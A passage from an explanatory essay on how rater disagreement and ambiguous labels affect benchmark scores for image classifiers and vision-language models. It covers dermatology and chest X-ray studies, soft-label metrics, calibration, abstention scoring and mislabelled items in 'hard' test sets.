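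The paper's better-known comparison, "from .95 to .73", is between the score of a published model and the adjusted score of an imaginary model that always gives the majority answer. The imaginary model's adjusted AUC was 0.734, only slightly higher than the published model's 0.726. Most of the fall therefore comes from disagreement among raters rather than from errors that a better classifier could have avoided. An adjusted AUC above 0.734 is still possible, because a model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would do better than one that outputs only the majority answer.

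Gordon and colleagues expected photographs of everyday objects to need little correction. Always giving the majority answer scored 91.1% on CIFAR-10H, against 62.6% on judging the credibility of articles. Their uncorrected figure for CIFAR-10H is 90.1%, while Schmarje and colleagues calculated 95.4% from the same votes. The two figures should be equal, and it is unclear why they differ. Gordon and colleagues also point out that a pilot of perhaps 1,000 items is enough to estimate the best possible score before anyone trains a model. If that score is low, the model's builders can rewrite the question first.

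### Skin conditions and uncertain labels

The scoring method can affect the choice between models, as an example from dermatology shows. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that use three photographs to identify one of 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had each ranked the conditions they thought possible. Earlier evaluations combined the rankings into one list and treated the top condition as the truth.

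Stutz and colleagues instead asked which label distributions could plausibly have produced the rankings. They drew 1,000 such distributions for each case and noted the top condition in each. Their adjusted accuracy is the share of draws in which the classifier's answer includes the top condition. In one case, the dermatologists' lists were split mainly between a benign growth of blood vessels and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier left melanoma out of its three suggestions and was right in 70% of draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second classifier named both conditions and was right in at least 99% of draws under both models.

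In at least a quarter of the cases, the top condition was far from certain. A classifier's accuracy on the whole test set could vary by up to four percentage points between draws, so a smaller gap between two classifiers may not show which is better. When the researchers required a classifier's two or three suggestions to match the top two or three conditions exactly, accuracy dropped sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. Some of that drop is unavoidable because matching three conditions exactly is a much harder test.

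These figures depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. They could not measure the right level of trust, so they varied it. With complete trust, adjusted accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Adjusted accuracy mainly reflects uncertainty about which answer most experts would choose. If thousands of experts split 55 to 45, there is no doubt which answer leads, so that answer would be counted as correct despite the disagreement. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes per image, the leading label was less than 99% certain for only 178 images. That is 1.8% of the test set, although the paper gives 0.2%.

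Two dermatologists who reviewed especially uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. A report on such a dataset should therefore not describe all disagreement between experts as labelling error.

### Chest X-rays by level of agreement

Averages can also hide where a model fails. Elangovan and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled each of 500 X-rays for several findings, and three more radiologists supplied answers for comparison. The researchers grouped the X-rays by how far the first five agreed. These are the results for whether an X-ray shows a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker:

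| Votes of the five radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| Four to one | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% | 21 points |

The model looks almost as good as a radiologist on the X-rays that the experts disagreed about, but it makes 14 times as many mistakes as a radiologist on those where the experts had no doubt. A benchmark with a larger share of disputed X-rays would have shown a smaller gap between the model and the radiologists, and somebody might have concluded that the model was ready for use.

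The paper's most striking example is weaker than it looks. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists in F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Overall the gap was only 0.02, but on the unanimous X-rays it was 0.35. The larger gap rests on six positive cases, 3.7% of the 162 unanimous X-rays. In accuracy, the gap was six points overall and seven on the unanimous X-rays. F1 also falls when positive cases are rare, even if the labeller is just as reliable. By the paper's formula, someone who matches the majority label 90% of the time gets an F1 of 0.90 if half of the cases are positive and 0.15 if 1% are.

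The models' ranking also changed with the level of agreement. Gemini 3 did better than the older Gemini 2.5 on the unanimous X-rays, but slightly worse on average on those where raters split three to two. Although newer models have replaced both, the pattern supports reporting results by level of agreement. Reporting only the unanimous items would also be a mistake, because it would leave out the cases where a doctor might want help.

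### Small changes at the top of a ranking

In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) calculate AUC directly from experts' votes. An image that 60% of experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive image and 0.4 of a negative one, rather than as entirely positive or negative. This takes no more computing time than ordinary AUC and gives the same result when the experts agree on every image. When votes are divided, even a perfect ranking scores below 1, so a drop from ordinary AUC to this version doesn't by itself show that a model is worse.

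They rescored ten models from a public CheXpert leaderboard. For an enlarged heart, the leading model fell to sixth place and the fourth rose to first. But those two models were only 0.004 apart under either measure, and all ten were within 0.014 of one another under the new measure, so the ranking might well change with a different sample of X-rays. For three of the five findings, the model or models in first place stayed there.

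A result from VinDr, another set of chest X-rays with three expert readings per image, is harder to dismiss. For collapsed lungs, the best of four simple classifiers had an ordinary AUC of 0.958, and the next had 0.928. When the AUC included the experts' votes, the first classifier fell to third with 0.903, and the former runner-up led with 0.924. Lionetti and colleagues also redrew the experts' votes 1,000 times to see how often the classifiers' rankings changed. The vote-based AUC gave significantly more stable rankings on three of nine tasks. For average precision, another measure of how well a model ranks images, the vote-based version was more stable on eight of nine.

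An average can also stay the same while many of the judgments behind it change. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared one fixed AI system with five pathologists who had marked cell nuclei twice. They worked first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with suggestions from a different system. Their average agreement with the fixed AI was 54.7% both times. In 19.6% of the 5,188 cases where a pathologist had judged the same nucleus twice, that pathologist switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the fixed AI. The 515 switches towards agreement and 503 away from it nearly cancelled out.

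Olayinka wanted to estimate how often the AI would agree with a future pathologist, not only with these five. The estimate ranged from about 41% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions, but the difference between the two rounds stayed near zero in most analyses. As with the bounds, the difference between two scores may be much more certain than the scores themselves. However, the nuclei came from only five patients, and the order of the two rounds was fixed, so we can't tell from this study what effect the suggestions had.

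### For and against leaving items out

Despite these alternatives, leaving out ambiguous items is still reasonable for some purposes. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this. Twelve people from community organisations in Montreal described 100 street scenes, half photographs and half computer-generated, under 30 headings that ranged from seating to overall impression. For headings that allowed only one answer, the majority answer became the label. The accuracy calculation excluded ties and scenes where the majority had chosen "not applicable" or "cannot judge".

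This policy makes sense because a tie supplies no label to compare with. Counting "not applicable" as an ordinary answer can also inflate a score, because a model and a panel that both decline to judge would count as agreeing about the scene. The drawback is that readers no longer see how often a model declined. Several of the seven models chose "not applicable" for overall impression more often than people did. This may be partly because models were instructed to use that answer when uncertain, whereas people could also choose "cannot judge".

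Each scene had only one to three raters, so excluding ties drops any scene where the only two raters disagreed. A scene with one rater can't tie, so its label stays even though nobody else has checked it. Mushkani's software can also score abstentions as ordinary answers, which lets readers see how much the policy affects the results.

Gordon and colleagues object to excluding disputed items because such items will still turn up when people use the model. Mushkani makes a similar argument about whole categories, such as how comfortable a street looks. If a benchmark drops them because people disagree, planners may still ask models about them, with no evidence of how the answers compare with people's. This argument is strong when the benchmark is meant to predict performance in use, but weaker when researchers only want to know whether a model can recognise a muffin, because clear images of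 muffins are enough to test that.

Excluding items can make a test harder as well as easier, even when the reason for excluding them seems unrelated to difficulty. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models* started with 318 skin cases that all three dermatologists considered good enough to judge, but kept only the 78 for which the researchers could reconstruct three separate sets of diagnoses from the published data. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 than about the 240 excluded cases, and their diagnoses were more divided.

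### What a report should state

- How the builders chose the items, who the raters were, and how many votes each item received.
- The question, the threshold, and the treatment of ties and unsure votes.
- How many items are settled, how many are ambiguous because raters split, how many because raters were unsure, and how many dropped out for other reasons.
- Accuracy on the settled items, with the settled share in the same sentence.
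- The lower and upper bounds for all items and, when comparing models, the number of ambiguous items on which they give different answers.
- Agreement with a random rater, next to the ceiling and the average rater's agreement with the others.
- Accuracy at each level of rater agreement, with the number of items in each group and, for rare classes, the number of positive ones.
- How often each model declined to answer.
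- Where to find the individual votes, so that others can apply a different rule.

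## Using ambiguous items in evaluation

Evaluators can use ambiguous items to test whether a model's confidence matches how people answer, even though these items can't show whether the model is right. Most image classifiers give a probability for every class, and evaluators who have the individual votes can compare those probabilities with each class's share of the votes. A model can also decline to answer, which is the best response on some items.

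Forcing a single answer onto such items can reverse a comparison between models. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected new votes on a sample of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on Ambiguous-MNIST, in which a generator blended two digits into each image and an existing classifier supplied the label. The raters' most common answer differed from the stored label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the blended ones. The researchers then trained the same small network on different labels and tested it on blended digits on which the raters had disagreed.

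| Network trained on | Accuracy against stored labels | Accuracy against raters' most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 88.0% | 56.3% |
| Raters' votes | 59.4% | 65.1% |

Both columns allow one correct answer per image, and they rank the networks in opposite orders. A network scores well in the first column mostly by giving the same answers as the classifier that supplied the labels.

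### Comparing probabilities with vote shares

If p(k) is the share of raters who chose answer k, and q(k) is the model's probability for it, the cross-entropy on one item is

cross-entropy = −Σₖ p(k) × ln q(k)

It is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares. A simpler measure is the total variation distance,

distance = ½ × Σₖ |p(k) − q(k)|

which is the amount of probability that would have to move from one answer to another to make the two distributions match. It runs from 0 to 1.

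Suppose 60% of raters answer yes to an item and 40% answer no.

| Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy with the votes | Distance from the votes | Cross-entropy with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% yes, 40% no | 0.673 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 99% yes, 1% no | 1.848 | 0.39 | 0.010 |

Both models give "yes" the higher probability, so their accuracy is the same. The first model clearly matches the votes better, because the second gave a probability of only 1% to an answer that 40% of people chose. If the builders replace the votes with the label "yes", the second model scores far better.

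The first model's cross-entropy is 0.673, the lowest possible for this item, because no model can predict each vote when raters are divided. Subtracting this minimum gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for the first model and 1.175 for the second. Cross-entropy and KL divergence penalize extreme confidence heavily. A model that gives yes a probability of 99.99% would have twice the second model's cross-entropy, but its distance would rise only from 0.39 to 0.40. This heavy penalty can be a disadvantage on an item with a few misclicks.

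### How many votes these scores need

One vote per item can be enough to estimate average cross-entropy over a large benchmark. Cross-entropy against the vote shares equals the average of the cross-entropies against the individual votes, so having few votes makes the result noisier but doesn't favour either model in a comparison.

The distance doesn't have this property. With one vote per item, the observed shares are always 100% and 0%. On items that truly split 60/40, the accurate model would average a distance of 0.48 and the overconfident one 0.40, so the overconfident model would score better. With five votes, the accurate model scores better (0.17 against 0.39) but still appears to be off by 17 points. With 50 votes, it appears to be off by about 6 points.

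This affects how to read a result from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026). Five people judged whether each of 225 images supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. The best of 13 vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, had an average distance of 0.39 from the votes. Having only five votes per image accounts for some of that distance, but probably not most of it.

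Finding out why a model is uncertain takes at least two votes per item. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. Among 100 scans with that prediction, doctors might be evenly split on every scan, or half the scans might be a clear yes and half a clear no, with the model unable to distinguish them. One opinion per scan gives about 50 of each answer in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors differ on about half of the scans in the first case and on none in the second. The paper proves that two votes per item are enough to estimate the average ambiguity of such a group, if ambiguity is measured by squared differences, but they provide little information about any particular scan.

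Estimating how divided raters are on each item takes more votes. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) drew random subsets from about 1,000 answers per text example. With 15 or 20 answers, the KL divergence from the full crowd's answers was already very low. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) measured how much models improved when they learned from more annotators' votes. Three annotators gave 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but only 51% of the possible improvement in telling which items were more divided. Twenty annotators raised the second figure to 89%. Both papers used text tasks with three possible answers, and the 2026 study leaves open whether its numbers hold for other tasks. An image benchmark with more classes may need more votes.

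### Calibration on split items

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 90% of the images on which it is 90% confident. Developers often adjust a trained model's confidence by temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A higher T makes the probabilities more even, and developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled items.

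If those labels are majority votes, the adjustment makes the model too confident on split items. Suppose 70% of raters choose one class for each image in a group and 30% choose another. The majority label is always the first class, so the confidence that best fits the labels is near 100%, but a randomly chosen rater would choose that class only 70% of the time.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset with such a group. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and correctness from 3.3% to 1.1% when they measured it against majority labels, so a developer with only those labels would have seen an improvement. But the gap grew from 6.3% to 9.6% when they measured it against answers drawn at random from the raters' distribution.

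They then used four datasets to compare temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to vote shares. For each dataset, the table gives the gap against random raters' answers for one of the two models they tested.

| Dataset | Votes per item | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | About 51, real | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI (pairs of sentences) | 100, real | 10.6% | 3.2% |
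| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 9, simulated | 18.7% | 9.8% |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5, simulated | 22.3% | 5.1% |

The votes in the last two rows are simulated, not cast by doctors who looked at the pictures. For ISIC 2019, the researchers drew them from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions, so every melanoma is treated as equally ambiguous, however typical it looks. Those rows test whether the method can recover ambiguity that the researchers put in. They don't show how overconfident a model would be compared with real dermatologists.

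The CIFAR-10H figure is about what one would expect. The most popular answer gets 95.4% of the votes on average, so a model that always gave that answer with complete certainty would be overconfident by 4.6 points. Tao and colleagues give the average agreement as about 80%, but their own results fit 95.4% better.

The remedy worked with only one randomly chosen vote for each of the 5,000 images used in the adjustment, reducing the gap on CIFAR-10H to 1.5%. More flexible adjustments that used majority labels didn't help. Estimating the average disagreement from the model's own confidence requires no votes. This reduced the gap to 1.6% on CIFAR-10H, but only from 17.0% to 15.5% for one of the skin-lesion models.

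However, the improvement is mostly in the average. On CIFAR-10H, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.112 to 0.110. The same temperature applies to every image, so it lowers the model's confidence overall but doesn't help it distinguish the images that raters disagree on.

Vote shares are also not always the right target. Suppose 100 photographs of snakes each split raters 70 to 30, and an expert confirms that the majority was right about 95 of them. A user who wants to know what the snake is needs a confidence of 95%, because the 70% vote share only predicts how a random rater would answer. Tao and colleagues call a random rater's answer the "true label", which suits items that have no correct answer beyond what raters say, such as drawings of birds, better than it suits photographs of snakes.

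### Whether models are unsure where people are

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested whether models are uncertain about the same images that people find ambiguous. They fine-tuned eight image classifiers from three families and compared them with the human votes on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of small greyscale photographs of faces. Up to ten raters had labelled each face with one of eight expressions, such as sadness or contempt.

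On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ faces, all eight models gave the same answer while the raters were divided. The researchers call these a critical failure, because agreement among the models would hide the ambiguity from anyone relying on it. But they count an image as divided if even one rater dissented. If each of 51 people misclicked 1% of the time, 40% of clear images would count as divided. At most 8.4% of CIFAR-10H images can fall below a 66% agreement threshold, so at least five sixths of the 50.4% have a settled label. The models were right to agree on nearly all of those. The FER+ result is more serious, because a stray click is less likely among ten votes and facial expressions are harder to judge.

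Rank correlations between the models' uncertainty and the spread of the votes are more informative. The correlation is 1 if the images have the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For single models, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Stray votes lower these figures too, because they largely determine the order of the clearer CIFAR-10H images.

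Pavlovic and colleagues found a much closer match in some of their digit models. They recruited 480 people, about six per image, who answered yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9. The table shows the correlation between a network's confidence and the share of raters who were unsure at least once. A strongly negative figure means the network was less confident where more people were unsure.

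| Network trained on | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' votes | −0.71 | −0.72 |
| Raters' majority answer | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| The classifier's labels | – | −0.10 |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Singh and Pakrashi trained on one label per image, and their correlations are about as strong as those in the middle row. The correlations differ from those in the top row, where the network was trained on the votes themselves. Singh and Pakrashi also attribute their result to training on single labels, which gives a model no information about ambiguity.

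Such a network would probably do less well on new images than the −0.71 and −0.72 suggest, because the researchers measured confidence during the last five rounds of training, apparently on images whose votes the network was learning. Their results on separate test images are better evidence. On blended digits that divided the raters, the KL divergence from the votes was 0.48 for a network trained on votes, 0.91 for one trained on majority answers and 1.61 for one trained on the classifier's labels. These were small networks and simple digits, and the researchers warn against assuming the same for natural photographs.

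Large vision-language models have done no better than the classifiers. Riedler and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.15 between model and human uncertainty on images, and 0.24 when a written description replaced the image. Having only five votes per item is again a limitation. If 80% of people would give one answer, all five raters will give it about a third of the time, making the item look unanimous. None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest current ones.

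People can disagree about an image and still be confident in their answers. On a scale from 1 to 6, Riedler's raters gave an average confidence of 5.4 when all five agreed about an image and 4.8 when they split three to two. A model could therefore reflect how much people disagree without reflecting how unsure they are, or the reverse.

When a model returns only text, testers often estimate its uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that this underestimates uncertainty on visually ambiguous pictures, because a model that is overconfident about what it sees keeps giving the same answer. Rewording the question produces more variation, but much of it comes from the wording rather than the picture.

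### Declining to answer

If enough raters choose "unsure", a benchmark can use it as the reference label. Under a 66% rule, enough of the Indian raters in CATS4ML chose "unable to tell" for the image of a possible Thanksgiving dinner to make that the label, but too few of the American raters did. A benchmark can mark a model correct for giving the same response if the model had that option and it meant the same thing as on the raters' form. The test also needs items with clear answers, because otherwise a model that always answers "unsure" would get a perfect score.

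When confident raters disagree, "cannot tell" is not their answer, and there is no label to match. The builders can still score a decision to decline if they say how costly a wrong answer is. Suppose an answer earns 1 point if a random rater agrees with it and loses 2 points otherwise, while declining earns nothing. If a share p of raters would agree, answering earns an average of

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

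points, so it pays to answer only when p is above two thirds. Now take 80 items that split 90 to 10 and 20 that split 60 to 40, and suppose that a model gives the majority answer whenever it answers.

| What the model does | Points against random raters | Points against majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 52 | 100 |
| Declines the 20 most divided items | 56 | 80 |
| Declines 20 items at random | 41.6 | 80 |

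When models are scored against majority labels, one that declines to answer the ambiguous items scores no higher than one that declines at random, and both score lower than one that always answers. This scoring discourages the caution that the benchmark's builders may want. The right penalty depends on how the model will be used rather than on the images, so 2 points may be too high for a tool that sorts holiday photographs and too low for one that classifies skin lesions.

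Developers often make a model decline to answer when its confidence falls below a fixed limit. Singh and Pakrashi tried a limit of 95% on the average confidence of their eight models, which then answered 84% of the CIFAR-10H images and 49% of the faces. They concluded that the limit does little to remove ambiguity, since people still disagreed about many of the images the models answered. However, their averages imply that votes were two to three times as spread out on the declined images, so confidence does carry some information about ambiguity. On a scale where 0 is unanimous and 1 is an even split across all the classes, the average spread on CIFAR-10H was 0.057 for the answered images, which implies about 0.17 for the rest. For the faces, the figures are 0.156 and about 0.33. Confidence would still be a poor guide to which particular images a person should review.

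### "Hard" test sets and wrong labels

When models do well on a benchmark, builders often make a harder one by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. Ambiguous items can pass this filter because the stored answer is only one of several that people would give. Items with wrong labels can also pass, even when everyone agrees what the picture shows. The two need different treatment because builders can correct a wrong label, but an ambiguous item has no single right label.

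In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how many of the images selected by such a filter have wrong labels. Guo ran 66 public classifiers trained on ImageNet labels on the benchmark's 50,000 validation images and checked the labels against ReImageNet. A label counted as wrong if its class was not among the objects that ReImageNet's raters had marked. All 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 images wrong. Guo left out those on which the raters were unsure, and 61% of the rest had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set.

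Three quantities determine the 61%. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of all images that pass the filter, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images that pass it, then the share of wrong labels among the images that pass is

θ = πc ÷ f

Of the 48,912 images with a definite ReImageNet decision, about 5,410 have a wrong label, so π is 11.06%, and 1,833 passed the filter, so f is 3.75%. Roughly 1,125 of the wrongly labelled images passed, so c is about 20.8%. The formula gives 11.06% × 20.8% ÷ 3.75%, or about 61%.

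Most wrongly labelled images don't pass the filter, because at least one of the 66 classifiers predicts the wrong label. But only 1.6% of correctly labelled images pass, so a wrong label makes an image about 13 times as likely to enter the "hard" set. Adding classifiers removes correctly labelled images faster than wrongly labelled ones. A filter with a single classifier let through a quarter of all images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Across such filters, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images that passed halved.

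Another 26% of the 1,833 images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier may have failed by naming a different one. Only 204 images (11%) had a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier named, and these are the ones someone building a hard test set wants.

ReImageNet's raters had been unsure about 59 of the 1,892 images that passed, or 3.1%, compared with 2.2% of the whole set. Counting all 59 as correctly labelled puts the share of wrong labels among the 1,892 at 60%, and counting them all as wrongly labelled raises it only to 63%.

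Which labels are wrong is less certain than these figures suggest. In ReaL, the earlier relabelling by Beyer and colleagues, 69% of the labels on the hardest images count as wrong, so the main result doesn't depend on one team's judgment. But the two relabellings often disagree about individual images, and ReaL accepts 44% of the labels that ReImageNet contradicts. Some of these disagreements are probably mistakes by one team or the other, and some may involve ambiguous images on which raters would have split their votes. ReImageNet records only one decision per image, so it can't distinguish mistakes from ambiguity.

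Guo measured disagreement directly in VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it. That was true of 19% of the 50,000 questions in the sample, but of 66% of the questions that all six vision-language models got wrong. The disputed share of these hardest questions rose to 77% when Guo counted a model as wrong only if fewer than three people had given its answer, so the models weren't simply being marked wrong for giving another answer that several people had given. Selecting the questions that models get wrong therefore collects disputed answers as well as wrong labels, though the figures for the two come from different benchmarks and can't be added.

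### Two published "hard" benchmarks

Guo also checked two benchmarks whose builders had used such filters. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 differently zoomed crops, and about half of the images come from ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of clear pictures of single objects, which people selected from web photographs that one type of classifier got wrong. Where no relabelling existed, one volunteer judged a sample of 200 images without seeing any model's answer. Two language models that accept images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged larger samples, and Guo counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it.

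| | ImageNet-Hard, images from ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard, other images | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the check | ReImageNet | One volunteer | One volunteer |
| Images with a definite decision | 5,464 | 143 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Share with a wrong label | 32% | 41% | 10% |
| Share of the wrong labels that both models caught | 40% | 65% | 7% |

ImageNet-A has no more wrong labels than ImageNet, and a likely reason is that people selected its images. But the volunteer marked 60 of its 200 images as unclear, compared with 14 that had a wrong label. The error rate is 7% if all the unclear images are counted as correct and 37% if they are all counted as wrong. One person's judgment doesn't establish that an image is ambiguous, but a panel might find that ambiguity is a larger problem in this benchmark than wrong labels. The volunteer also accepted four of 14 labels that were known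 to be wrong, so the true error rates may be higher.

The two models missed most of the wrong labels in ImageNet-A and in the first half of ImageNet-Hard. They had caught 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet images that Guo had selected with similar filters, but they caught only one of 14 in ImageNet-A. Builders who use models to look for wrong labels in a benchmark therefore have to measure the miss rate on that benchmark against people's judgments.

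Correcting the labels had little effect on the top classifiers' results. Guo rescored 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, counting an answer as correct only if ReImageNet's raters had found that class in the picture. The best classifier's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and classifiers in the top ten moved by at most two places. The best classifier gained credit for some answers that were wrong under the old labels, but lost credit for others that had matched a wrong label.

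Builders can keep hard images and remove most of the labelling errors by having people check the images that pass the filter. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that showed only the labelled class according to both relabellings. Another 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on the full 5,735 and 44% on the 444. The 444 were therefore still hard, but much of the full set's apparent difficulty had come from its labels.

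### Images of medium difficulty

Models disagree on some images that people agree on. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran 11 very different models on ImageNet's validation images. At most one model was wrong on 46.0% of the images, and at most one was right on 11.5%. The remaining 42.5% account for nearly all the differences between the models. A reviewer suggested that these medium-difficulty images might simply have ambiguous labels.

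Meding and colleagues used two existing sets of human answers to check whether ambiguity explains why models differ on the medium images. In the crowd check for *Pervasive Label Errors*, at least one of five workers had dissented on 9% of the medium images, compared with 8.8% for ImageNet as a whole. In a laboratory experiment, four people had agreed on 513 of 607 medium images (85%). The researchers concluded that ambiguity is only a minor reason for the differences between models.

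The first comparison is weak evidence because the workers saw only images that an algorithm had flagged, and the calculation treats the rest as if everyone had agreed about them. The second is better, but it has no matching figure for the easy or the hardest images, so we can't tell whether 85% is unusually low.

Meding and colleagues' conclusion about medium images is compatible with Guo's about the hardest ones. Their findings are harder to reconcile on the hardest images, where Meding and colleagues thought that label errors had only a minor influence. They found the errors with an automatic method, which may not have flagged the same images that ReImageNet's raters later found to be mislabelled. When Guo applied a filter that let through 10.8% of the images, close to Meding's 11.5%, 41% of those it let through had a wrong label.

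Meding and colleagues suggest comparing models only on images of medium difficulty. On these images, the mistakes of many pairs of models were nearly independent, whereas on the full set the models had seemed to fail on the same pictures. Leaving out the hardest images would also remove many of the wrong labels concentrated among them. But it would discard the 204 correctly labelled pictures of single objects that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, and only people who look at the pictures can separate those from the roughly 1,125 with wrong labels.
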